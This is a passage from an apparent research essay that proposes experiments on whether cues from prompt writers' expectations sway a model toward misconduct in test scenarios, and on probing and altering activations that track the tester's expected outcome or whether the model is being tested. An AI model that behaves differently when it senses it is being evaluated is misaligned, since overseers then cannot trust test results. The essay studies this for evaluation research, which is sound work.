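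Researchers could run a version of the walking-speed experiment without changing the model. They would give writers the same scenario outline, tell half that models usually misbehave in it and half that models usually behave well, and ask each to write the full prompt. They would then run every prompt and, in fresh conversations, ask the model what each writer expected. If the model misbehaved more often on prompts from writers who expected misconduct, but guessed the writers' expectations no better than chance, cues in the prompts would have moved its behaviour towards an outcome it couldn't identify. That would refute the premise that a model must infer an expectation to meet it, but would leave open whether the writers' expectations had affected the model through the plot or through subtler signs.

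#### Inference that a model doesn't report

Only evidence from inside a model could show that the model had inferred something about the researcher without reporting it. Researchers would need to find a pattern in its activations that tracks the outcome a prompt's author expects, alter that pattern, and see whether the model's behaviour changes while its stated guess stays the same.

Andreas's examples show that each of these steps is possible in small models, for simple properties of an author. In recent models, researchers have altered only the internal signals that track whether the model is being tested. To look for a signal that tracks the result the tester expects, researchers could start with the writers' prompts, since each would come with a known expectation.
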